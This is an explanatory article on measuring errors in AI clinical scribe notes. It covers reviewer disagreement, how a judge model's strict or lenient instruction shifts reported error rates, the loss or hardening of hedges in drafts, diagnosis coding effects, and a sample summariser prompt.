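Doctors often disagree about errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judging whether a clinical error was present had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.260. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, a vendor's research team, in which ten clinicians judged whether the errors flagged by an automatic judge were real, with an AC1 of 0.24. If they had to answer yes or no, two of them picked at random gave the same answer at most 62% of the time. The judge's verdicts fell within the clinicians' range of disagreement, so a single doctor who disagrees with such a judge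 hasn't shown that it is wrong.

### Four reasons to disagree

A coefficient measures how much reviewers disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them has missed something. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators mark unsupported content in summaries of short passages. Most were specialists in detecting such errors, and half had published on the subject. When they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It rose sharply after they discussed their differences, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that even experienced professionals overlook errors. Persuasion could also explain some of the rise, although the annotators had been told to keep their original judgments if they were confident.

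Reviewers may also know different things. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators marked "mainly bilious" as an error in a doctor's description of a patient's vomiting, and the lead clinician agreed. Literally, "bilious" means the vomit contained bile. But the paper notes that doctors can also use the word by convention for vomit with no worrying features, so this doctor may have written it out of habit. A reviewer who knew the convention might have accepted the phrase.

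Bao and colleagues removed passages about European sports because their annotators didn't know the terms. A hospital can't leave out conversations from its cardiology clinics, so it needs a reviewer who knows cardiology.

Other reviewers agree on what the patient said but set different thresholds for an error. The man with stomach pain said he took ibuprofen "pretty much every day", which became "daily" in his note. One careful reviewer might flag that change while another lets it pass.

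A written rule can narrow this gap. Fox and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.177 when two language models graded how much facts from consultations mattered. With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading a different set of facts reached 0.662, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the rubric. Two clinicians later used the rubric on separate samples of errors. Their grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

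Finally, the conversation may support two defensible readings, as when the answer to "No chest pain?" is "Yeah". More care or medical knowledge won't settle what the patient meant. If a clinic required reviewers to flag every unclear answer, they would agree on the label but still not know whether the patient had chest pain.

### What borderline cases do to agreement

Researchers have measured how much less reviewers agree when they must label doubtful cases. Bao and colleagues' annotators had four labels for the 660 summaries in the final collection. "Consistent" and "unwanted" were for clear cases, "benign" was for unsupported content that a reader would find acceptable, and "questionable" was for cases where people might disagree.

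The annotators' agreement on the clear labels alone was 0.748 by Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance. It was 0.679 when the researchers grouped benign summaries with the consistent ones, and 0.58 when they also counted "questionable" as a separate label. Some of that last drop may have come from the extra label, which gave annotators one more way to disagree.

The choice of labels also changed which models looked best:

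| Model | Summaries with unwanted content | Summaries with unwanted, questionable or benign content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st of 10) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 84% (joint 7th) |

These models are obsolete, and the rates are far higher than for ordinary summaries because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. A buyer comparing two scribes could still see the reversal, since a scribe that adds many harmless inferences will do well only if reviewers ignore them.

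In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguity directly. Professional linguists labelled 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decisions, judging 131 sentences (17%) to be ambiguous, meaning faithful under one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful under another. The kappa for these labels was about 0.73, so even specialists don't always agree on what is ambiguous.

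One of their examples, from a news summary, mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports the sentence if it means Trump's comments on climate change, and Brexit as a separate topic, but not if it means he commented on both.

Koupaee and colleagues then removed the ambiguous sentences and retested several automatic checkers, all of which matched the human labels better. Some improvement was expected, because the ambiguous sentences were the hardest to judge. The result also measures agreement between software and people, so it doesn't show how much better two human reviewers would have agreed. A clinic can't leave out the hard cases, because a patient who gave an unclear answer about chest pain still needs a note.

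Neither study isolates ambiguity in the source. Bao and colleagues removed passages that contradicted themselves, and Koupaee and colleagues looked for summary sentences that had two meanings. Clinical notes are often clear even when the conversation was ambiguous. A note may read "denies chest pain" when the patient's answer could be taken more than one way. A clinic therefore can't use the 17% figure to work out how many of its own disagreements come from ambiguous talk.

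### Should reviewers settle on one label?

Some researchers think disagreement is worth keeping. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often aren't due to carelessness, because they persist when researchers collect more ratings or give raters more context. AmbiFC, a collection of fact-checking claims, also treats conflicting verdicts as potentially valid and links them to features such as underspecified wording.

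Disagreement between reviewers can show a doctor which question to ask again. Suppose three reviewers check "Denies chest pain", and two accept it but one flags it. If the clinic records only the majority verdict, the entry will look as reliable as one that all three accepted.

There are also good reasons to settle on one label. If a reviewer flagged an allergy as invented because they missed the line where the patient mentioned it, keeping their verdict preserves a mistake. A buyer comparing scribes needs a count, and a developer testing a checker needs to mark its answers right or wrong. Reviewers who know that any disagreement is acceptable may also stop trying to resolve disagreements that they could settle.

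How reviewers should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. They should correct slips, look up missing knowledge, and apply a written rule when their thresholds differ. If the conversation itself supports two readings, they should keep both verdicts. This only works if they have recorded how they understood the conversation, because the two labels alone don't show why they disagree.

### How Fox and colleagues counted errors

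Fox and colleagues' August 2026 audit is the best evidence of how much the reviewer's instructions matter. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. British clinicians had recorded 57 with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, for a total of 565 notes across all three scribes.

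The researchers then counted errors in three steps:

1. A language model searched each note 12 times, usually for one particular kind of error. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.
2. Two models from different developers reviewed each of the 5,898, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so.
3. When the two disagreed, a third model decided.

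This left 618 verified errors, or roughly 265 after merging those that one correction would fix. At least one appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The largest group concerned allergies and medicines. In one note, a dose of up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets became "500mg", half the maximum dose. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that couldn't have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

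None of the scribes had access to a patient's record, and they sometimes invented details it would have contained. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error drops to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of the verified errors. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was independent, upheld all 12 of hers. However, the researchers had mixed in 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or people may tend to agree with whatever is flagged for them, and these samples can't distinguish between the two explanations.

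### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then had one of the models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors. They used the same evidence and settings but gave it a new, lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
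|---|---|---|
| Model A, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model B, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Model A, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the reviewer's instruction raised the share of scribes' notes judged to contain an error from about one in four to almost all. The model changed its verdict on 902 possible errors, each time from rejecting the error to upholding it. We would expect this pattern if only the threshold for an error had changed, since a different understanding of the conversations would presumably have changed some verdicts the other way. The choice of model also mattered, with Model B flagging nearly twice as many notes as Model A under the same strict instruction.

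The strict figure of 27.8% and the lenient figure of 96.5% could both be useful, though neither is the true error rate. The strict figure roughly indicates how many notes contain an error that is hard to excuse, which matters to somebody deciding whether a scribe is safe. The lenient figure is closer to how many notes a doctor would want to edit, which would help a practice manager estimate how much time the scribe will save.

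One line of an instruction can affect a whole class of errors. A prompt for an automatic judge, printed in Fox and colleagues' companion study, lists "denies fevers, chills, weight changes" as acceptable boilerplate if the doctor asked about the patient's general health. A judge that follows this line could accept a denial of fever when nobody had mentioned fever. A clinic that wanted to catch invented denials would have to delete the line, and its reported error rate would probably rise.

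### Hardening is the hardest error to verify

The strict reviewers upheld some kinds of error far more often than others:

| Kind of error | Possible errors | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
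| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

The reviewers upheld hardening (the bottom row) least often of all the kinds of error that Fox and colleagues looked for. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge how firmly the doctor meant a diagnosis. If a doctor says "It seems to be sinusitis" and the note says "Sinusitis", a reviewer looking for a reason to excuse the note can easily find one. The reviewers were instructed to reject any error that had a defensible excuse, so they were bound to reject many cases of hardening.

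The figure of 4.5% therefore doesn't show that hardening is rare or harmless. In two groups of verified errors, scribes recorded plans or options as if they had happened, and all three scribes made errors of this kind. In one case, a scribe recorded an ECG that the patient still had to book as performed that day. In another, a scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Under the severity rubric, 44 of these 46 errors were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

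The lenient instruction narrowed the differences between kinds of error. In the sample of 115 notes, the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A vendor who reports a low error rate under a strict standard may therefore have excluded most of the errors from hedges, tentative plans and other ambiguous talk. A buyer who cares about these errors should ask for a separate rate for hardening and a few of the complaints that the reviewers rejected.

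### How far to trust the audit

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, an evaluation company that benefits if buyers distrust the error rates vendors produce for themselves. They have released their prompts, verdicts and the 618 errors, but not the scribes' notes. Anyone with accounts at the vendors can repeat the audit on new notes.

The experiment is more convincing than the headline rate because it compares two instructions on identical material, and the effect is too large for small design flaws to explain. Vachhani and colleagues, who have the opposite commercial interest, report a shift in the same direction, from 35.2% to 9.1% of claims.

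There are several reasons to be more cautious about the 31.3% figure. The consultations involved no real patients and were all in English. One model both searched for errors and acted as the stricter reviewer, and nobody knows how many errors the search missed. The researchers ran the strict review only once, although the models' answers can vary between runs. The share of notes with an error also ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from, so the overall figure depends on the mix of sources.

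The audit doesn't include notes that doctors wrote themselves for the same consultations, so it can't show whether a clinic would have more or fewer errors without a scribe.

### Why published error rates don't line up

According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England guidance updated in July 2026 requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors, omissions and other faults, and to keep auditing their own notes. Fox and colleagues found no official standard for producing such a rate. A supplier whose notes resembled the 115 in their experiment could honestly report an error in 27.8% of notes or in 96.5%.

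A headline figure can depend on a threshold that the figure itself doesn't show. For example, one vendor reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

Published studies also use different denominators for their error rates. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences from notes written by a language model, and the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. Palm and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers one yes-or-no question about each note and reported hallucinations in 31% of a scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Both studies come from people connected with vendors.

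The notes in one study were not necessarily twenty times better than those in the other. Suppose each note has 30 sentences, so that 100 notes contain 3,000. At a rate of 1.47%, about 44 of those sentences contain a hallucination. About 36 of the 100 notes will have at least one if the hallucinations are scattered at random, but only 11 will if they come four to a note. We can't tell from the rate per sentence alone which is closer to the truth.

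The results for omissions are even harder to compare. Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. That percentage has a different denominator from their hallucination rate, so their sum isn't a total error rate.

The similarity between Palm and colleagues' 31% and the Composo audit's 31.3% is a coincidence, because they counted only hallucinations, while the audit also counted omissions, misplaced text and other errors. The 20% for physicians' own notes suggests that the reviewers interpreted "hallucination" broadly, since a doctor may properly write down something that nobody said aloud.

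Suki, the company whose scribe Palm and colleagues tested, has since raised doubts about such ratings. Its *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* describes a test on 84 pairs of notes in which the raters couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination.

Two error counts for the same notes can differ widely. A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) compared a vendor's AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automatic reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automatic reviewer may have flagged errors that weren't there. Bergman and colleagues published both figures, which at least lets a buyer see how wide the range is.

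| Study | What it counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | AI notes | 31.3% |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | AI notes | 31% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with a hallucination | Sentences in the notes | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences left out of the note | Sentences in the transcripts | 3.45% |
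| Bergman and colleagues | Notes with an error, found by clinicians | AI notes | 6.2% |
| Bergman and colleagues | Notes with an error, found by software | AI notes | 24.4% |

One published result uses the same denominator as the Composo audit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that physicians who assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes found accidental omissions in 18%. The audit verified omissions in 15.4% of its notes. The figures are close, but busy physicians and adversarial AI reviewers could easily have missed or rejected different omissions, so the match is weak evidence that either figure is right.

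These differences are unlikely to disappear soon. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers test scribes, found that none of the studies it covered used an established, published validation framework.

### A protocol for reviewing notes

A clinic can make its own review informative, even though it can't make other people's error rates comparable. The following protocol needs two reviewers who work separately at first. It takes longer than a quick read, so a clinic might use it only for claims about allergies, medicines, diagnoses and plans in a sample of notes.

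1. **Record the reading first.** Each reviewer reads or listens to the exchange and writes down what the speaker committed to, before looking at the draft. For "No chest pain?" and "Yeah", a reviewer might write "Probably has no pain, but could mean that he does." A reviewer who has already seen "Denies chest pain" is more likely to hear the answer that way.

2. **Then label the claim.** The reviewer compares the draft with the reading and applies the clinic's written standard. If there are two plausible readings, the reviewer gives a label for each, as Ding and colleagues' annotators did for ambiguous sentences.

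3. **Compare the readings before the labels.** This usually shows why the reviewers disagree:

| What the records show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer missed a line | A slip | Correct the label |
| One reviewer didn't know a term or convention | Different knowledge | Look it up or ask a specialist |
| Same reading, different labels | Different thresholds | Apply the written standard, or improve it |
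| Different readings, both defensible | Ambiguous conversation | Keep both and ask the clinician |

4. **Keep the split.** The clinic should save each reviewer's original reading and label, even if it also needs a final verdict. Fox and colleagues could compare their strict reviewers only because they had stored each model's verdict before the third model settled the disagreements. If the clinic clarifies its standard halfway through, the reviewers should apply the new version to the earlier notes too.

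5. **Publish the instruction with the rate.** Readers need the exact wording that the reviewers followed, what they counted, what they divided by and how they handled splits. They also need the number of notes. In Fox and colleagues' sample of 115 notes, the strict rate of 27.8% had a margin of error running from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to separate two scribes that differ by ten points.

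A clinic's report might then read: "Two GPs compared 200 notes with the recordings and flagged any unsupported claim that could affect care. Both found an error in 24 notes (12%). Only one GP found an error in another 14 notes (7%), and in five of those the patient's answer was unclear. The full instructions are attached."

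## Writing the uncertainty into the note

Even when two reviewers agree that an answer was unclear, someone has to decide how to record it. In an invented example, a 78-year-old man and his daughter see his doctor after he falls in his kitchen. The scribe's draft makes seven things sound more certain than they were, and each needs a different correction.

| In the consultation | Draft | Better version | Remedy |
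|---|---|---|---|
| "I probably tripped on the mat." | "Tripped on mat" | "Probably tripped on mat" | Keep the hedge |
| Daughter: "He's been muddled all week." | "Confused for one week" | "Daughter says he has been muddled all week" | Name the speaker |
| "I came over all swimmy." | "Vertigo before fall" | "Felt 'all swimmy' before fall" | Quote the words |
| "You didn't hit your head?" "Yeah." | "No head injury" | "Answered 'Yeah' to 'You didn't hit your head?'; may or may not have hit it" | Give both readings |
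| Daughter: "He takes something to thin his blood." | "Takes warfarin" | "Takes a blood thinner, name not established" | Write "not established" |
| Doctor: "Halve the water tablet until Friday." | "Reduce water tablet" | "Halve water tablet until Friday", with a link to that moment | Link to the transcript |
| Doctor: "We could do some blood tests." | "Blood tests ordered" | To the doctor: "Did you order blood tests?" | Ask before filing |

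### Keeping the speaker's words

Keeping "probably" adds only one word to the note. It is worth including here because a faint needs different tests from a trip, and a clinician who reads "Tripped on mat" may see no need to check for a faint.

The scribe should also keep the patient's own hedge where it can. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* counted 94 adverbs that 34 patients used to show how sure they were. Nearly all were "probably" or "maybe". The patients said "likely" only three times and "possibly" once, so a scribe that writes either word has usually replaced the one the patient used.

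Some translations are safer than others. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies that asked lay people to put a percentage on such words. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, then put the same question to four chatbots:

| Word | Lay people's average | Range of the four chatbots' averages |
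|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18% | 18–21% |
| Possible | 43% | 14–56% |
| Probable | 70% | 63–75% |
| Likely | 72% | 67–74% |
| Very likely | 84% | 77–90% |

Changing "probably tripped" to "likely tripped" would make little difference to these readers, but "possibly tripped" would make the trip sound much less likely. The averages also varied widely among the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, from 34% to 71% for "common". The chatbots are now obsolete, and none of these figures measures how a doctor would read the words.

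In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, most people preferred numbers, alone or alongside words. A scribe should therefore keep "about one in ten" if the doctor says it, but it can't turn the doctor's "unlikely" into a figure.

Naming the speaker takes two or three words. Readers assume the history came from the patient, so the note needs to identify the speaker only when someone else gave the history or when two people disagree. Starting every line with "Patient reports" wastes space and makes "Daughter says" easier to miss.

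Quoting the patient is useful when a clinical term would narrow the meaning. "Swimmy" might mean that the room was spinning or that he was about to faint, and "vertigo" covers only the first. The quotation is barely longer than the draft, but a note full of quotations would be little better than the transcript. The next doctor also has to interpret the quotation, and a search of the record for "dizziness" won't find it.

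### Recording what nobody settled

Giving both readings takes the most words and leaves the next reader unsure which is right. It fits when both readings matter and nobody can find out which is correct. The doctor in this case can examine the man's head or telephone him, and should, because a head injury is more dangerous for somebody on a blood thinner. If the doctor can't reach him, the note can give both readings.

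Writing "name not established" takes three words and keeps the scribe from inventing a detail, as some scribes do. It also helps to say why the fact is missing. A clinician who reads "daughter doesn't know the name" will know to check with the pharmacy, while one who reads "not asked" will know to ask the patient. No note can list everything that nobody asked, so it should include these entries only for facts that somebody needs for a decision.

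A link to the transcript adds no words to the note, but following it takes time. Links are most useful for doses, allergies and plans, which are quick to check and dangerous to get wrong. Each link should open the question, the answer and the next few turns, in case the speaker changed what they said.

A link also shows only that a passage exists. A doctor who sees a link beside "No head injury" has to open it to discover that the answer was "Yeah". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether 14 language models could back up their answers to 222 clinical questions with exact quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported every detail of only 37.1% of the claims. The task was harder in some ways than linking a note to one conversation, so the gap may be smaller for scribes.

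Asking the doctor is the best way to resolve an ambiguity when the doctor knows the answer, because it interrupts one person once and spares everyone who later reads the note from having to consider a hedge. The question about blood tests takes a few seconds if asked straight after the visit, and the final note can then say "Blood tests ordered" or leave them out.

### How one word changes a diagnosis code

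In the United States, coders turn the diagnoses in a note into standard codes, which also go on the claim for payment. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, in force since October 1, 2026, coders must not code a diagnosis from an outpatient visit that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected", and code the symptoms instead. But if a hospital inpatient's diagnosis is still "probable" at discharge, they give it the same code as an established one.

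| Diagnosis in the note | Code after an outpatient visit | Code after a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| "Probable pneumonia" | Symptoms, such as cough and fever | Pneumonia |
| "Cough and fever, cause not established" | Symptoms | Symptoms |

An outpatient scribe that shortens "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia" puts pneumonia on the patient's record and on the claim. Dropping "probable" from a hospital discharge summary doesn't change the code. But if the hospital doctor mentioned only the symptoms and the scribe adds "probable pneumonia", the stay is coded as pneumonia, just as it would be if the scribe had added "pneumonia".

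The inpatient rules also affect notes that offer two diagnoses. If a doctor writes "either pneumonia or heart failure" in the discharge summary, the coder treats both as confirmed. According to the CDC guidelines, uncertain inpatient diagnoses are coded this way because the tests and early treatment resemble those for the established disease. This may be sensible for hospital statistics, but a later reader can learn how sure the doctor was only from the note, not from the code.

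### What clinicians do to hedges in AI drafts

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, is the largest study of hedges in AI scribes' notes. It compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the notes clinicians eventually filed, using 62,811 pairs of note sections, such as the history or the assessment and plan. Software matched similar sentences in each pair, picked out the words the clinician had replaced, and searched the old and new wording for 536 hedging terms.

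| Hedges in the replaced text | Sections |
|---|---|
| None in the draft, at least one in the final note | 4,803 |
| At least one in the draft, none in the final note | 3,135 |
| At least one in both | 1,953 |
| None in either | 52,920 |

Three reviewers had labelled each term as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. By this measure, clinicians' edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. In another 612, the changes cancelled out, and the remaining 56,243 had no edits that affected certainty.

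The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which occurred 71 times. For the lay readers in the table above, this lowers the implied probability from about 72% to 43%. The second most common was from "or" to "if". The list of hedges included both words, although "or" doesn't always express doubt, as in "take with food or milk".

Length may explain much of the result. In the sections with at least one hedge, the clinicians lengthened the replaced text from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80, an increase of 55%. The number of hedging terms grew by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, so there were about 5.5 per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after it. The extra hedges may have come with the extra words. Longer text would also tend to score as less certain, because the list has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty.

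The comparison also leaves out most of the editing. Clinicians replaced 52,542 sentences, but they deleted 216,199 and added 165,939. The added sentences contained 77,981 hedging terms, and the study doesn't report how many the deleted ones contained.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare either version with the conversation, which is a more basic limit. If a clinician changes "likely pneumonia" to "possibly pneumonia", the scribe may have overstated what the clinician said, the clinician may have seen a clear X-ray after the visit, or the clinician may want protection in case the diagnosis is wrong. In earlier interviews that the study cites, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection.

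The study shows that many clinicians want different hedges from the ones in their drafts, but not that the drafts were unfaithful. An added hedge could make a note less faithful to what the doctor told the patient. A good first step would be to check the 71 changes from "likely" to "possibly" against the recordings.

The differences between products are equally hard to interpret. Sections that became less certain outnumbered those that became more certain by 2,648 to 2,041 for one vendor and by 792 to 475 for the other. The second vendor's drafts may have been more overconfident, or different kinds of clinic may have used its product. Edits also varied by specialty, with dermatologists' leaning toward uncertainty and endocrinologists' toward certainty.

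### Do language models keep qualifiers?

Experiments that compare a model's output with its source avoid this problem, though none of the following used consultations. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific abstracts and articles. For example, one trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. A scribe would make the same mistake if a patient said, "It didn't hurt when I walked yesterday," and the note read "Walking does not cause pain."

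DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did better with that instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the instruction backfired. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the percentages are out of date, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

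In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". Another model judged that between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than their source. Four of the five paraphrasing models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

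Larger models also changed the certainty of these sentences, GPT-5.4 in 19% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 27%. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences that the judge could match. The judge for whole reports has been checked less against human opinion, and even for single sentences the human raters agreed only weakly with one another.

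The errors built up when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A consultation may also go through several rewrites, from cleaned transcript to note to referral letter, so each version should start from the original conversation where possible.

The evidence closest to a consultation comes from transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, which Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) summarised in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" fell from about 46 per 1,000 words in the transcripts to about nine in the summaries. Words expressing certainty also became less common, so the summaries hadn't simply become more assertive.

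Another model then identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. Wake and colleagues found that the summaries had lost emotional and social cues as well as hedges, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the missing hedges. The summarising model was small and old, and a current one might keep more of these details.

### Can a note have too many hedges and flags?

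A doctor with ten minutes per patient could reasonably object that writing the uncertainty into the note would bury the important facts. AI scribes already write longer notes than clinicians do, and doctors stop reading closely when the drafts are usually right. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said in *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (Medical Economics, 2026) that nobody would be fully attentive to the 50th note after 49 perfect ones.

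Hedges can also lead to unnecessary tests. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a finding that a scan report reading "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" had a 75% likelihood of leading to another scan, compared with 2% when the report just called it a benign cyst. The extra words caused needless scans and worry if the radiologist was sure the cyst was benign, but removing them could have hidden a tumour if the radiologist wasn't sure.

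The objection is a good argument against hedges that nobody meant and flags that nobody needs. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the lenient instruction produced an average of about nine complaints per note, some of them duplicates, compared with about one under the strict instruction. Doctors might read one flag per note, but they would soon learn to ignore nine. The objection is still a weak argument for deleting a doubt that the speaker expressed.

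Wachter has suggested marking the note green when the system is certain and yellow when it couldn't make out a word or found a conflict within the note. The idea is Wachter's own, though it appeared in coverage of a University of Edinburgh review of AI scribes.

A yellow signal would suit a drug name that was inaudible. It would be less useful for the man's fall, because the software may have heard "I probably tripped" perfectly, and the doubt is the man's own. His doubt should stay in the note permanently. The software's doubt about what it heard should be shown to the doctor and removed once the doctor has settled it. If both were marked in the same colour, the reader wouldn't know which was meant.

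Green is the more dangerous colour because a model that has confidently misread "Yeah" would show green beside "No head injury", giving the doctor less reason to check. Marking the specific claim yellow and giving the reason would be safer than assigning one colour to the whole note.

Seuren, Williams and Cresswell examined 27 articles for the Edinburgh review, *Beyond productivity* (2026), and concluded that scribes have a "written language bias" (quoted in STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes*). A signal based on the transcript is also limited in this way. It can't turn yellow for a silence, although silence may show hesitation or discomfort, as epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) points out.

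The University of Edinburgh also says, in its account of the review, that scribes should preserve the patient's voice. That supports quoting patients and keeping their hedges, but it isn't evidence that doing so improves care. Only 13 of the 27 articles reviewed were empirical, and the analysis of risks relied largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

### A short instruction for a summariser

A developer or clinic could begin with an instruction like this and test it before use:

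> Draft a clinical note from this transcript. Include only what the speakers said or clearly conveyed, and do not add a diagnosis, dose, date, finding or denial. Keep the speaker's degree of certainty about timing, amounts, causes, diagnoses and plans. Say who gave the information if it was not the patient, and record a diagnosis as the doctor's only if the doctor stated it. If a speaker corrects their own statement, use the last version. If two people disagree, or if a later statement conflicts with an earlier one without correcting it, record both. Distinguish what the doctor did, ordered, planned and only mentioned. Quote a few of the speaker's words where a clinical term would narrow their meaning. If a question got no clear answer, write "not established". After the note, list up to three questions for the doctor, most dangerous first, each with the relevant lines of the transcript.

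The instruction doesn't ask for accuracy in general terms, because that backfired for most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Belem and colleagues gave models a more specific request, to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, but the share of altered paraphrases of scientific findings only fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models had leaned toward overstatement, and with the new request they understated about as often as they overstated. Line 2 could therefore lead a model to write a note that calls a severe penicillin allergy "possible".

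The worst failures would come from ambiguity that the model doesn't detect. If it takes "Yeah" to mean that the man didn't hit his head, it has no reason to apply line 7 or ask a question under line 8, so it will write "Denies head injury" and appear to have followed every line. It also can't recover a "not" that the speech recogniser dropped.

Other failures are easier to see. The model may quote a proposal the doctor later withdrew, or write "not established" about a question the patient answered ten minutes earlier. It may leave out an allergy because the instruction doesn't list the facts a note must contain. With a limit of three questions, it could also fail to mention a fourth doubt.

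A second model can check the draft for some of these errors. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six ready-made questions about certainty, such as whether a summary turns a speculative idea into an established fact. Four of the six cover only overstatement, so a clinic should add one about whether the summary makes a firm statement sound doubtful. It should also run the same test consultations with and without the instruction, and count claims that become less certain as well as those that become more certain.
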